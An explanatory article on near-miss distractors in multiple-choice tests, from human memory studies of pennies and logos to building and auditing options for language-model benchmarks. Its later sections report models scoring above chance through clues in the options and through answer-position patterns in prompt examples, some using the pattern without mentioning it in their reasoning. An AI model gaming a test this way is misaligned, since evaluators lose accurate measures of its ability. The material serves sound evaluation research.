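# Near-miss options in multiple-choice tests: telling exact recall from approximate matching

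## What is a near-miss option, and what is it meant to show?

Test writers call the right option in a multiple-choice question the key and the wrong ones distractors. Distractors are usually separate ideas, such as Sydney, Melbourne and Perth in a question about the capital of Australia, where the key is Canberra. A near-miss distractor is the key with one small change, made by swapping two parts, leaving one out or replacing one. If the key is a four-step procedure, a near miss might list the same steps with the middle two reversed. Test writers use near misses to find out whether a person, or a language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT, remembers something exactly or only roughly.

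### The penny experiments

Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams gave the classic demonstration of how rough everyday memory can be in *Long-term memory for a common object* (1979). They tested Americans' memory of the US penny, a coin most of their subjects must have handled thousands of times.

In one experiment, 20 people drew the coin from memory. Psychologists call producing an answer unaided recall. Marmie, Rully and Healy (1993), who later repeated the task, report in *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Unstudied U.S. Coins* that these 20 people, on average, included a feature and put it in the right place only 39% of the time. Castel, Nazarian and Blake (2015) describe the typical mistakes in *Attention and Incidental Memory in Everyday Settings*. People put features in the wrong place, moved them from the other side of the coin, such as the words "United States of America",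 which belong on the back, or added features from other coins.

Drawing is hard, though, and a person might recognize a penny without being able to draw one. So Nickerson and Adams also tested recognition by showing people 15 drawings of the penny and asking them to pick the accurate one. The accurate drawing was the key. The other 14 were distractors that closely resembled it, made by moving, omitting, adding or changing features. According to *how well do you know the penny*, a retelling by a sports blogger called iceman, a little over 40% of people chose correctly. The chance level, or the share who would be right by guessing blindly, was one in 15, or about 7%. People clearly knew something about pennies, but more than half of them chose an inaccurate drawing.

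A person can answer a task like this in two ways. In exact retrieval, they consult a stored record that specifies every part of the answer and its order. In approximate matching, they choose the option that most resembles what they know, without having a record of every part. Memory researchers make a similar distinction between verbatim memory and memory for the gist. Approximate matching is enough to tell a penny from a dime and a quarter. Exploratorium's *What's going on?* (1998), part of a science museum's online version of the penny test, explains that people probably remember only enough about an object to recognise it in everyday life. Approximate matching fails when the real penny appears among 14 altered ones, because all 15 drawings look like pennies.

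*The Apple of the mind's eye* (Blake, Nazarian and Castel, 2015) describes a later experiment with a simpler object, the Apple company's logo. The researchers asked 85 students in Los Angeles to draw the logo and then to find it among eight versions. The versions covered every combination of right and wrong for three features, which were the direction of the leaf, the side of the bite and the shape of the bottom. One was therefore the real logo, three had one error, three had two errors and one had all three. Strictly speaking, only the three with a single error are near misses.

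Of the 85 students, 47% chose the real logo, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing, and only one drew it without error. Part of this gap between recognition and recall comes from the scoring, because a perfect drawing had to meet 14 criteria, while the eight logos in the choice task differed on three. The students could also have scored about 47% without any of them remembering all three features exactly. If each had been sure of two features and guessed between two versions of the third, about half would have chosen correctly.

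The students were also poor judges of their own memory. In a follow-up, 26 others rated their confidence that they could draw the logo at an average of 8.6 out of 10 before trying and 5.5 afterward. Confidence had almost no relation to whether students picked the right logo from the eight. Asking people whether they remember something exactly is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. Blake and colleagues add that recognition might have been much better if the other logos had belonged to rival companies. They did not run that comparison, but the claim is hard to doubt, because the students' memory would have been the same and the distractors would have been easier to reject.

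### An answer rebuilt from a pattern

In *A schema for common cents*, Rubin and Kontis (1983) studied what people rely on to draw a coin if they have no exact record of it. They gave 125 psychology students a sheet with eight empty circles and asked them to fill in both sides of the penny, nickel, dime and quarter. The heads of the real coins make a good test because all four carry the same three inscriptions (the date, "Liberty" and "In God We Trust") but in different places.

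Rubin and Kontis then constructed a typical drawing for each coin. They started with the direction in which most students had drawn the face and added the most frequent pairing of an inscription with a place. They then added the next most frequent pairing that used a different inscription and a different place, and chose a third in the same way. Apart from the portrait and the value, the result was the same for all four coins. The face looks left, "In God We Trust" runs along the top, the date sits at the lower right and the coin's value runs along the bottom. No American coin then in use looked like this, because none had its value on the head side. In the typical drawing, the value replaced "Liberty". The penny was the only one of the four coins with a face turned to the right, but 70 students drew Lincoln facing left and only 42 drew him facing right.

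Very few students invented an inscription for their coins, apart from the odd joke such as "Have a nice day". Their errors were in the arrangement. Rubin and Kontis took this as evidence of a schema, a general pattern of what a coin looks like, which people use to reconstruct any particular coin. To check, they told 75 other students to design a new coin worth 2, 7 or 20 cents that would fit in with the existing ones, and not to be creative. The typical head was the same again. These students could not have been remembering a 7-cent coin, so the pattern must have come from somewhere more general.

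Rubin and Kontis allow that the typical coin, a composite of many people's drawings, may not exist in any single student's head. Their counts give some support to this caution, since students put a value on the head side only 91 times across all four coins, or in fewer than one drawing in five. But the students moved the same inscriptions to the same places whichever coin they were drawing. This is awkward for test writers, because a distractor that happened to fit the pattern might look more like a penny to many people than the real penny does.

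The pattern is not all that people are capable of. Marmie and colleagues had 32 students in Colorado draw a penny from memory, and also let them study an unfamiliar coin, a 1941 dime, for one minute. The 16 students who drew the penny before seeing the dime did even worse than the original group, with 28% of features present and in place against the 39% of 1979. The dime went much better. The researchers scored each drawing twice, once for whether a feature appeared anywhere and once for whether it appeared in the right position:

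| Share of features | Penny, never studied | Dime, studied for one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Present anywhere | 61% | 81% |
| Present and in the right position | 29% | 69% |

A minute of deliberate study led to better recall than years of handling, even for students who didn't draw the dime until a week later. The two scores for the penny also show that students remembered most of its parts but not where they went.

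Time had a similar effect on memory of the studied coin. Among the 16 students who drew the dime both on the first day and a week later, the share of features they included fell from 88% to 76%, while the share they both included and placed correctly fell from 84% to 54%. The position of the word "Liberty" was among the details forgotten, although the word ran across the top of the coin and the experimenters had called it a liberty dime. The group was small, and several students had looked at other coins during the week, but the result suggests that an exact memory can become approximate because people forget the arrangement of the parts sooner than the parts themselves. A question that tests only which parts belong would not detect this change.

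### When almost right is wrong

None of this causes problems when people use coins, because, as Rubin and Kontis point out, they tell coins apart by size, colour and edge and don't need the lettering. Rubin and Kontis also describe how people confused the US Mint's Susan B. Anthony dollar with the quarter, which was close to it in size, colour and edge. The designs were quite different, but that didn't help because people had never needed to look at them. The Mint had unintentionally made something like a near miss, since the dollar resembled the quarter on the features people relied on.

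In other fields, getting a small detail wrong can have serious consequences. A nurse may remember the right drug, patient and route but still give ten times the dose by recalling 0.5 milligrams as 5. Changing "may" to "shall" in a lease clause about roof repairs turns the landlord's option into an obligation. Chemistry students learn to add acid to water because adding water to concentrated acid can make it boil and spit. A student who remembers the acid, the water and the need for care, but not the order, could still get hurt.

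In all three cases, an approximate answer has the right subject and vocabulary, so a reader who didn't check the one detail that matters would accept it. Ordinary distractors don't test that detail either. If a question lists the right dose of the right drug alongside three unrelated drugs, anyone who knows what the drug is for can answer it. If the options are 0.5, 5 and 50 milligrams of the same drug, knowing what it is for is no longer enough to choose between them.

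### How a language model answers a multiple-choice question

The same worry applies to language models, which people now consult about doses, contracts and procedures. A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. To test a model with a multiple-choice question, a researcher puts the question and all the lettered options into a single text that ends where the answer should go. The model processes all of this text before it answers, so it can use every option, and the differences between them, in computing its answer.

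Researchers then get the model's answer in one of two ways. They can let it write a reply, perhaps after some written reasoning, and take the letter from that reply. Or they can compare the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, without having it write anything, and count the most probable letter as its choice. Suppose the probabilities are 0.46 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.05 each for C and D. The recorded answer is A, just as it would be if A had a probability of 0.99, so researchers can't tell how close B came unless they keep the probabilities.

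Either method tests recognition, because the model only has to give the letter beside the correct dose or clause, not produce the dose or clause itself. A high score on ordinary questions therefore has the same two possible explanations as a person's choice of coin. Training may have left the model able to reproduce the exact answer, or only able to favour the option that best fits the topic.

Near-miss options are meant to tell these explanations apart, for both people and models. All the options share the subject, the wording and most of the detail, so a rough idea of the answer should not favour any of them. If test-takers can tell the key from its near misses only by exact memory, then one who chooses the key more often than chance must have exact memory. That conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is harder to establish. A student who remembers only which way the leaf on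 the Apple logo points can already rule out half of the eight options.

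## How are transposed, omitted and substituted options made?

To make a near miss, a test writer needs a key whose parts come in a fixed order, such as a five-step procedure A B C D E. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models built from 6,885 procedures on the how-to site wikiHow, gives a real example for blurring the background of a Zoom call on a phone. The steps are to open the Zoom app (A), join a meeting (B), tap the three-dot menu (C), tap the background setting (D) and tap Blur (E).

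Swapping B and C gives a transposed option, A C B D E. Leaving out C gives an omitted option, A B D E. Replacing E with another step, X, gives a substituted option, A B C D X. X might be "choose a picture", which would put a beach behind the caller instead of a blur. This mistake is realistic. When Rahmani and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, write the whole procedure, it reached the right menu but then chose a replacement background.

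### Measuring the size of a change

Edit distance is the standard measure of how far apart two sequences are. NIST's *Levenshtein distance* (2019), an entry in the US standards agency's dictionary of algorithms, defines it as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Strings usually consist of letters, but the same count works for steps. An option that omits a step is one deletion away from the key, and an option that replaces a step is one substitution away. An option that swaps neighbouring steps B and C is two edits away, because B has to become C and C has to become B.

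Counting a swap as two edits makes it look like a bigger change than an omission, although a person can make either in a single slip. Frederick Damerau had treated a swap as one error in *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (1964). When a word wasn't in its dictionary, his program searched for an entry that differed from it by one wrong, missing or extra letter, or by one swap of neighbouring letters. In a test on garbled text, it found the right word for over 95% of such errors, which had made up more than 80% of the misspellings he examined. The version of edit distance named after him therefore counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit.

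| Change to A B C D E | Example | How many there are | Levenshtein distance | Damerau version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbours | A C B D E | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap two steps further apart | A D C B E | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave out one step | A B D E | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace one step | A B C D X | 15 | 1 | 1 |

The 15 replacements assume three plausible alternatives for each step. That makes 30 near misses in all, or 24 if the writer allows only one edit in Damerau's sense. Damerau also counts an extra letter as an edit, which would correspond to an option with an added step. Such an option tests much the same knowledge as a substituted one, since both contain a step that doesn't belong.

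### What each change tests

Suppose a question offers the key (A B C D E) and three distractors, one transposed (A C B D E), one omitted (A B D E) and one substituted (A B C D X). Someone who knows only that the answer is about Zoom backgrounds has to guess among all four, and scores 25% on average. Someone who knows which steps belong, but neither their order nor their number, can reject only the substituted option and scores 33%. Someone who knows the full set of steps but not their order can also reject the omitted option and scores 50%, and only someone who remembers the exact sequence scores 100%.

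The 33% holds as long as the person judges each option separately. If they recognise C in the other lists and notice that A B D E lacks it, they will also score 50%.

A writer can also use three distractors of the same kind, and the predictions then change a good deal:

| What the test-taker knows | One of each kind | Three transposed | Three omitted | Three substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the topic | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
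| Which steps belong, but not their order or number | 33% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| The full set of steps, but not their order | 50% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Every step in order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If all three wrong options are substituted, a test-taker can get a perfect score without knowing the order of the steps. Someone who knows all five steps but not their order can only guess when all three are transposed. A reader who is told that a test "uses near misses", but not which kinds, therefore learns little about what a high score on it means.

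An average score can be ambiguous too. Consider a test in which every question has one transposed, one omitted and one substituted option. A test-taker who scores 50% over many questions may know every set of steps but none of the orders, or may remember a third of the procedures exactly and guess at the rest (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2). Their wrong answers will all be transposed options in the first case, but evenly spread over the three kinds in the second.

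All these figures hold only if memory is the only way to tell the options apart, which isn't really true of the Zoom procedure. Nobody can tap Blur before opening the menu that contains it, so a person can work out much of the order without having learned it. The omitted option is also visibly shorter than the others. An order set by convention, such as that of the amendments in the Bill of Rights, is harder to work out.

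### Quotations, codes and numbers

The same three changes work on anything with ordered parts, such as the words or phrases in a quotation or the characters in a code. The quotation below comes from the preamble to the US Constitution, and the door code is invented.

| | Quotation | Door code |
|---|---|---|
| Key | provide for the common defence, promote the general Welfare | 4719 |
| Transposed | promote the common defence, provide for the general Welfare | 4179 |
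| Omitted | provide for the defence, promote the general Welfare | 479 |
| Substituted | provide for the common defence, protect the general Welfare | 4716 |

Some codes include a checksum that can reveal this kind of change. The last digit of a bank card number, for example, is calculated from the others, so a test-taker who does the calculation can reject most near misses without remembering the number.

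Quantities are harder to alter well, because a small edit to the digits can greatly change the value. Replacing the first digit of $28,843 with a 9 is one edit and more than triples the amount. Swapping the last two digits, which the Damerau version also counts as one edit, changes it by only 0.03%. Distractors should be close in digits if the question tests whether someone remembers a figure digit by digit. Closeness in value matters more when testing whether someone has calculated a result or only estimated it.

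*Backtrader-Bench* (Zhao and Raissi, 2026) uses distractors that are close to the key in value. It tests whether language models can run a backtest, a simulation of how a trading strategy would have done on past prices. The software computes the right answer and makes distractors by scaling it by factors between 0.7 and 1.3, with a little random variation. In 20,000 simulated questions, the distractors were between 7% and 33% from the key, with a mean of 20%, and the nearest one was 12.8% away on average. In one question, about the largest fall in a portfolio's value, the key is $28,843.29 and the distractors are $23,351.09, $34,032.42 and $35,256.48. These are all about a fifth too low or too high, so a rough idea of the size doesn't help much. The 7% minimum also prevents anyone from arguing that a distractor is the right answer after rounding.

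Not all of Zhao and Raissi's questions work this way. In a question about the strategy's first purchase, the key is 668 shares at $71.67 on April 16, 2020, and every distractor changes the number of shares, the price and the date, so anyone who remembers one of the three can answer. No memory is needed, because the simulated account starts with $50,000 in the standard set-up and the key is the only purchase that costs less than that. A near-miss version would keep two of the three details and change the third.

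### Facts about who did what

When the key is a statement about people, its parts are the people and what they did or said. Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues (2026) built questions of this kind from recorded conversations of 7 to 23 minutes for *SEABED*, a test of how well models understand Southeast Asian speech. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write the questions, each with ten options, and gave it a long list of rules.

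The model must first list the facts the speakers stated that could fill each part of the answer. The key pairs these facts correctly. A distractor keeps one fact from a correct pair and replaces the other with a different fact from the same list. At least six of the ten options must differ from the key by exactly one fact or pairing.

One of the resulting questions asks how two people on a phone call get strong savory flavors into their food. In the key, the caller uses instant seasoning packets and the receiver combines fresh aromatics from scratch. The transposed option swaps the two people's methods. The substituted option is right about the caller but says the receiver leaves the cooking to a parent. A model that recalls the topic of the conversation, or even every method mentioned in it, still has to match each method to the right person.

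The rules also require that the facts be plausible in each other's places. If the options pair three remedies with three groups of patients, and each remedy makes medical sense for only one group, a model with enough medical knowledge can find the right pairing without using the recording.

Omission doesn't suit facts of this kind because the shortened option is still true. For example, "The caller uses instant seasoning packets" is true even though it leaves out half of the key. Rajgarhia and colleagues effectively exclude such options by requiring every option to contain the same number of facts.

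It is less certain how closely the finished questions follow the rules. Rajgarhia and colleagues ran automated checks, including one for questions that a model can answer from the text alone, but did no systematic human review. In a question about one speaker's food aversions, the three distractors they print change one, two and all three items of a meal. The rules allow this because three of the nine distractors may differ from the key by more than one fact.

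### Where replacements come from

A writer can make transposed and omitted options from the correct answer alone, but substituted options need believable new material. If everyone can see that "put the phone in the freezer" is not a step in blurring a background, a four-option question effectively has three options, and someone who knows only the topic will average 33% by guessing rather than 25%.

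One source of these options is people's recorded mistakes. Braam, van der Velde and van Rijn, in *Generating Competitive Distractors from Student Error Data*, started with over 12 million answers that Dutch secondary-school students typed while practising German vocabulary. They kept wrong answers with a similarity of at least 0.70 to the right word, based on the Damerau version of edit distance. The usual formula for similarity is one minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer word. By that formula, a six-letter word can contain at most one wrong letter, and a ten-letter word at most three.

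Braam and colleagues then dropped answers with three-letter sequences that don't occur in German, which were probably typing slips, and ranked the rest by how often students had made them. This gave them 4,118 distractors for 2,059 words. Only 2.38% came from a misspelling rule, such as exchanging "ie" and "ei", rather than from a student. They give the example of the French word "maison", with the distractors "maisson" and "miason". They had not yet tested whether students choose these misspellings when they see them beside the right word. That test matters because a student who types a misspelling might still recognise the correct spelling.

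Wrong options can also come from other items in the same category as the key. *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes programs that search for such items in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, or in ontologies, which are experts' maps of the concepts in a subject. One project used a biology ontology to find concepts that share some properties with the key but differ in at least one important relationship.

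For steps in a procedure, Rahmani and colleagues use a similar approach in tasks where the model has to pick a missing step from four candidates. Software turns every step in the collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then retrieves three wrong candidates:

- the step most similar to the missing one, from a different procedure
- the step most similar to the procedure as a whole, from another procedure in the same category
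- a step found in the same way, but from a different category

Only the step most similar to the missing one is designed as a near miss. It is typically the same action with a different setting or level of detail. The step from a different category is a basic check that the model takes the task into account. However, searching for the most similar step may return one that would work just as well as the missing step.

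### Can language models supply the mistakes?

Language models are the cheapest source of distractors. In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) had two models write three distractors for each of 429 school maths questions. When the models reasoned first, each reproduced 52% of the distractors that human experts had written, compared with 34% and 42% when they did not. Giving one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, the correct answer raised its share to 56%.

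These figures probably understate how good the distractors are, because one misunderstanding can lead to several wrong answers. When Zengaffinen and colleagues described a student error to DeepSeek-V3.2 and had it answer based on that error, its answer was consistent with the error 92% of the time but matched the experts' distractor for it only 62% of the time.

Matching experts is also different from matching students. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students. They compared the probability a model gave to each distractor's letter with the share of students who chose that distractor. The correlation was 0.28 to 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When a model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with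 33% for a random choice among three distractors. They tested models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, which are now old.

Two later studies got similar results. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), the best model identified the distractor that students most often chose 50.3% of the time, against a baseline of 33.3%. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), students simulated by language models predicted quite well how hard a question was, but the wrong answer they most often chose matched real students' on only about 31% to 47% of questions. In all of these studies, the models only had to choose among existing distractors, which is easier than inventing a tempting one.

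A writer also can't rely on whether a distractor looks like something a student would say. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human judges took 83.7% of programs with model-written errors for students' work, and rated them more plausible than real students' programs (4.27 against 3.78). But the models' errors were textbook misconceptions, tidier and less varied than the students' errors. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models' distractors resembled one another but generally not the ones people had written. Using several models may therefore add less variety than a test writer expects.

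Zengaffinen and colleagues distinguish distractors that alter the surface of the key from distractors that follow from a misconception. If the right answer is 4/3, then −4/3 is a surface change. A student who divides 1/3 by 1/2 and forgets to invert the second fraction gets 1/6 instead of 2/3, and a teacher who sees 1/6 knows what went wrong. Near misses are surface changes by design, and teachers usually can't learn that much from them, so some educators would object to using them at all. This is a good reason not to use them to diagnose misunderstandings, but it matters less when the aim is to find out whether someone has an exact record, as long as the distractors still tempt people who don't. Misspellings like those that Braam and colleagues collected are useful because they are close to the key and real students produced them.

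### Rules for writing the options

As is usually advised for multiple-choice questions, near-miss options should have the same form and about the same length, and all should fit the question grammatically. Rajgarhia and colleagues limit each option to 20 words and require at least eight of the ten options to share a sentence structure. Any distinctive word in the key must also appear in at least three distractors, so that a model can't find the key by matching one word to the recording.

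Omitting a step makes an option shorter, so it is hard to keep all the options the same length. A writer can make up for the missing step by splitting another in two, but the option then has two changes and is no longer a near miss. It may be better to omit a detail within a step, such as "common" in the quotation above, which shortens the option only slightly.

Braam and colleagues also cite requirements from the literature that distractors be plausible, definitely wrong and sufficiently different from one another. Near misses can't be very different from one another, but a writer can change a different part of the key in each. The key may then stand out as the option most similar to all the others.

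The hardest requirement is that the option be definitely wrong, because a small change to a correct answer often leaves it correct. For example, wikiHow's instructions for checking how long a Linux computer has been running are to open the terminal and type "uptime -p". Typing "uptime" alone gives the same information in a different format, and the automatic judge that Rahmani and colleagues built accepted it as valid. Using it as an omitted option would be unfair to anyone who knows Linux. The writer could instead ask which version reproduces the article's instructions. This makes the key the only right answer, but the question then tests memory of a text rather than knowledge of how to do something.

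Language models can mistakenly include the correct answer among the distractors. Zengaffinen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 did this an average of 0.39 times per question when it wrote distractors without reasoning first, and 0.02 times when it reasoned first.

The key needs checking just as carefully, because if it has a small flaw, one of the near-miss distractors may be the corrected version. With ordinary distractors, such a flaw does little harm because the key is still the best option. Rahmani and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1, to remove unnecessary steps from the wikiHow procedures and correct the order where needed. Three people then checked each of 200 results, and 81.5% were judged correct by a majority.

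## Can the right option be found without knowing the answer?

A question with a flawless key and three believable near misses can still fail if the options together point to the key. In the earlier example of an invented door code, the options were 4719, 4179, 479 and 4716. Three of the codes begin with 47, three end in 9 and three have four digits. Only 4719 has all three features, so someone who has never seen the door can pick the right code.

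The writer makes each distractor by changing the key at a different point, so at any given point most of the options still match the key. A test-taker can therefore find the key by choosing the option that agrees with the majority on every point.

### The most typical option

Edit distance gives a way to measure this. Suppose a question about a five-step procedure offers the key (A B C D E), a transposed option (A B D C E), an omitted option (A C D E) and a substituted option (A B X D E). The table counts the edits between each pair, with a swap of neighbours as one edit:

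| | A B C D E | A B D C E | A C D E | A B X D E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E (key) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A B D C E | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A C D E | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| A B X D E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The correct option is one edit from every distractor, but the distractors are two edits from one another, because each changes the correct option in a different way. If a swap counts as two edits, the correct option still has the lowest total distance to the other options (4, against 5, 5 and 6).

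Test-takers can use this clue without calculating anything. X appears in only one list, so it probably doesn't belong. Three lists contain B, so the one without it is probably incomplete. The two remaining lists differ in the order of C and D, and the list without B, though wrong, also puts C first. Someone who knows only the topic should score 25% on such questions, but can score 100% by reasoning this way.

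The key can still be found if all the distractors are transposed options. Two lists that are each one neighbour swap from the key are always two edits from each other, so the totals are again 3 for the key and 5 for each distractor. If every distractor omits a step, the key is even easier to spot because it is the only complete list. The clue disappears if all three distractors replace the same step, as in A B X D E, A B Y D E and A B Z D E, because every option is then one edit from every other, but the question then tests memory of only that step.

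Test writers have known about this clue, which they call convergence, for decades. In *Convergence principles*, White and Zammarelli (1981) set out three formal rules for deducing the right answer from the options alone. They applied the rules to two intelligence tests and reported an experiment that supported their idea.

NBME, which develops exams for American doctors, gives a medical example in its 2021 guide to writing questions. The question asks in what form, and on which side of the nerve membrane, local anesthetics work best. The five options are:

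- anionic, inside
- cationic, inside (the key)
- cationic, outside
- uncharged, inside
- uncharged, outside

"Anionic" appears only once, and "outside" appears less often than "inside", so a shrewd test-taker keeps "cationic, inside" and "uncharged, inside". Three of the five options involve a charge, which favours the cationic form. Counting the differences between options gives the same shortlist, since each of these two differs from the other four by a total of five features, while each of the remaining three differs by six. NBME attributes the flaw to writers who start with the correct answer and rearrange it to make the distractors, which is also how writers make near misses.

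NBME's remedy is to balance how often each term appears. *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), a handout from NCCPA, the body that certifies physician assistants, recommends removing repeated terms altogether. This doesn't work for near misses, which consist almost entirely of repeated terms.

Numerical options can give a similar clue, because writers tend to make the key a middle value, as NCCPA also points out. Zhao and Raissi made their trading distractors by scaling the right answer up or down. If each distractor is equally likely to land above or below the key, the key is the smallest or largest of the four values only a quarter of the time. Picking one of the two middle values at random is then right 37.5% of the time instead of 25%. The writer can prevent this by first choosing at random how many distractors, from zero to three, will be larger than the key.

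### Crossing two changes

For procedures, a writer can balance the options by choosing two changes and using every combination of them. Here one change replaces A with X and the other swaps C and D:

| | C before D | D before C |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with A | A B C D E (key) | A B D C E |
| Begins with X | X B C D E | X B D C E |

Every option is now one edit from two of the others and two edits from the third, for a total of 4. Half the lists begin with A, and half have C before D, so neither feature has a majority to follow. Any of the four could be the key, as long as X is as believable a first step as A.

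Blake and colleagues' Apple logo test had this structure with three features instead of two, so the real logo was no more typical than the rest. If each mismatched feature counts as one difference, every logo has a total of 12 differences from the other seven.

Crossing also solves part of the problem with omitted options. If the writer drops A instead of replacing it, the options are A B C D E, A B D C E, B C D E and B D C E. The key is no longer the only complete list, but a test-taker who prefers longer options can still narrow the choice to two.

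This repair has two drawbacks. X B D C E is two changes from the key, so only two of the three distractors are near misses. Knowing one feature also lets a test-taker rule out half the options. Someone who knows which steps belong, but not their order, can reject both lists with X and will score 50% by guessing between the other two. Someone who remembers that C comes before D but has forgotten how the procedure starts will also score 50%.

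Wrong answers help tell these people apart. The first will choose A B D C E when wrong, and the second will choose X B C D E. Neither has a reason to choose X B D C E, but someone guessing blindly will choose it in a third of their wrong answers.

Another way to hide the key is to make convergence point to a wrong answer, which NCCPA considers acceptable. The writer builds the other three options, including the key, around a distractor. If the writer always did this, test-takers could learn to avoid the most typical option, so that option should be the key in a quarter of the questions. In the other three-quarters, two of the three distractors may be two changes from the key. Crossing has only one such distractor per question, so it is usually the better choice.

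### Scores without the question

Researchers use a choices-only test, which hides the question and shows only the options, to find out whether the options contain any clues to the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions held back from training. The last column below puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

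| Benchmark | Guessing | Choices-only accuracy | Chance-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| GoldenSwag (endings for everyday scenes) | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

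MMLU has the lowest adjusted score, and its questions come from exams written for people. MMLU-Pro uses distractors from GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten. The trained model did slightly better on it than on MMLU, even though more options should make the key harder to find. The model reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU for which a language model wrote both the questions and the options.

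Two of these benchmarks were attempts to fix earlier ones. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag. The trained model had scored 87% on HellaSwag, so the cleaning made the correct option easier for it to find. The first version of TruthfulQA had four options, and other researchers had shown that picking the odd one out often worked. The new version has only one wrong option, so that strategy is no longer possible, but others evidently still work.

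These figures measure how much the options reveal to a model trained to look for clues. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro with that training and 23% without it. Chandak and colleagues also caution that a model may not use such clues when it is also given the question. They would rather drop the options and have a second model compare free-form answers with the answer key.

None of the six benchmarks consists of near misses. Near misses share most of their wording, so the key and the distractors differ less in style. But a model trained on questions with one transposed, one omitted and one substituted option would only have to learn to pick the most typical option.

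### Cheating or inference?

Researchers disagree about what success on a choices-only test means. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) took the common view that clues in the options may let models "cheat", and advised writers to produce all the options in the same way. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, which may explain why models score very high when they see only the choices.

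They also recommended contrast sets, in which two questions have the same options but different correct answers, so a model that ignores the question can't get both right. In one example, the options are "the sun" and "rain". The first question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the second asks which increases moisture.

Later that year, two of the three researchers argued for a more lenient view. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options from three benchmarks without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%.

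They then read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote before answering ARC questions. Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. A model that rejects an option because rabbits don't eat mice is using biology, which is what the question was supposed to test. When models guessed the question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they then chose the correct option and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one.

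This is good evidence that choices-only success can involve real knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of that success does. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, though these explanations passed several checks. A model may also have seen the question in training and be remembering rather than guessing. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

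*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into a tool for checking benchmarks. The tool reports a shortcut only when models pick the correct option without seeing the question and also guess the question wrongly. On TruthfulQA, this rule cut the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6% (the 83% matches Chandak's figure by coincidence). The 6% may be too low, because the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online and models may have remembered many of them. TruthfulQA was also the only one of the 12 audited benchmarks with widespread convergence clues.

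When the options are near misses, guessing the question from them is too easy to be informative. For example, four versions of a line from the Constitution leave little doubt about what the question is. A model that has memorized the exact line will choose the key, and so will one that picks the most typical version. Both will also guess the question correctly, so BenchMarker would not report a shortcut in either case.

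A better check is to use material that no test-taker can have learned, such as invented codes or procedures, and to write the options by the same rules as in the real test. If models still score well above chance, they must be getting clues from the options or the format.

### Nonsense questions

In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested the format with 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question had four options, also random words, and a key chosen at random. Nobody can know the answers, so models should score about 25%. Under the standard format, none of the 13 models averaged below 40%, and some scored above 95%.

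The models did this by using the examples in the prompt. Researchers often show a model a few answered questions before the real one, and Nowak and colleagues showed five. When they moved the correct answer in the real question, they moved it to the same position in the examples. If the answer to every example was C, a model could infer that the next answer was also C. Some models mentioned the pattern in their reasoning, while others used it without mentioning it.

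Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and had the models write out the full text of their answer. The models' median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 percentage points. Several fell close to 25%, but others stayed near 50%.

Their method needs adjusting for near misses. They used software to pick the option closest in meaning to the model's answer. The software could easily confuse A B C D E with A B D C E, so a near-miss test should match answers to options word for word. The options in their experiment also had nothing in common with one another, so it couldn't measure convergence. Measuring that would require nonsense sequences with near-miss distractors.

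### Longer and shorter options

Invented material can also show whether models prefer options of a certain length. In ordinary tests, the key is often the longest option. NBME explains that writers take more care over it and add caveats and teaching points. In near-miss tests, an option that omits part of the key is shorter than the key.

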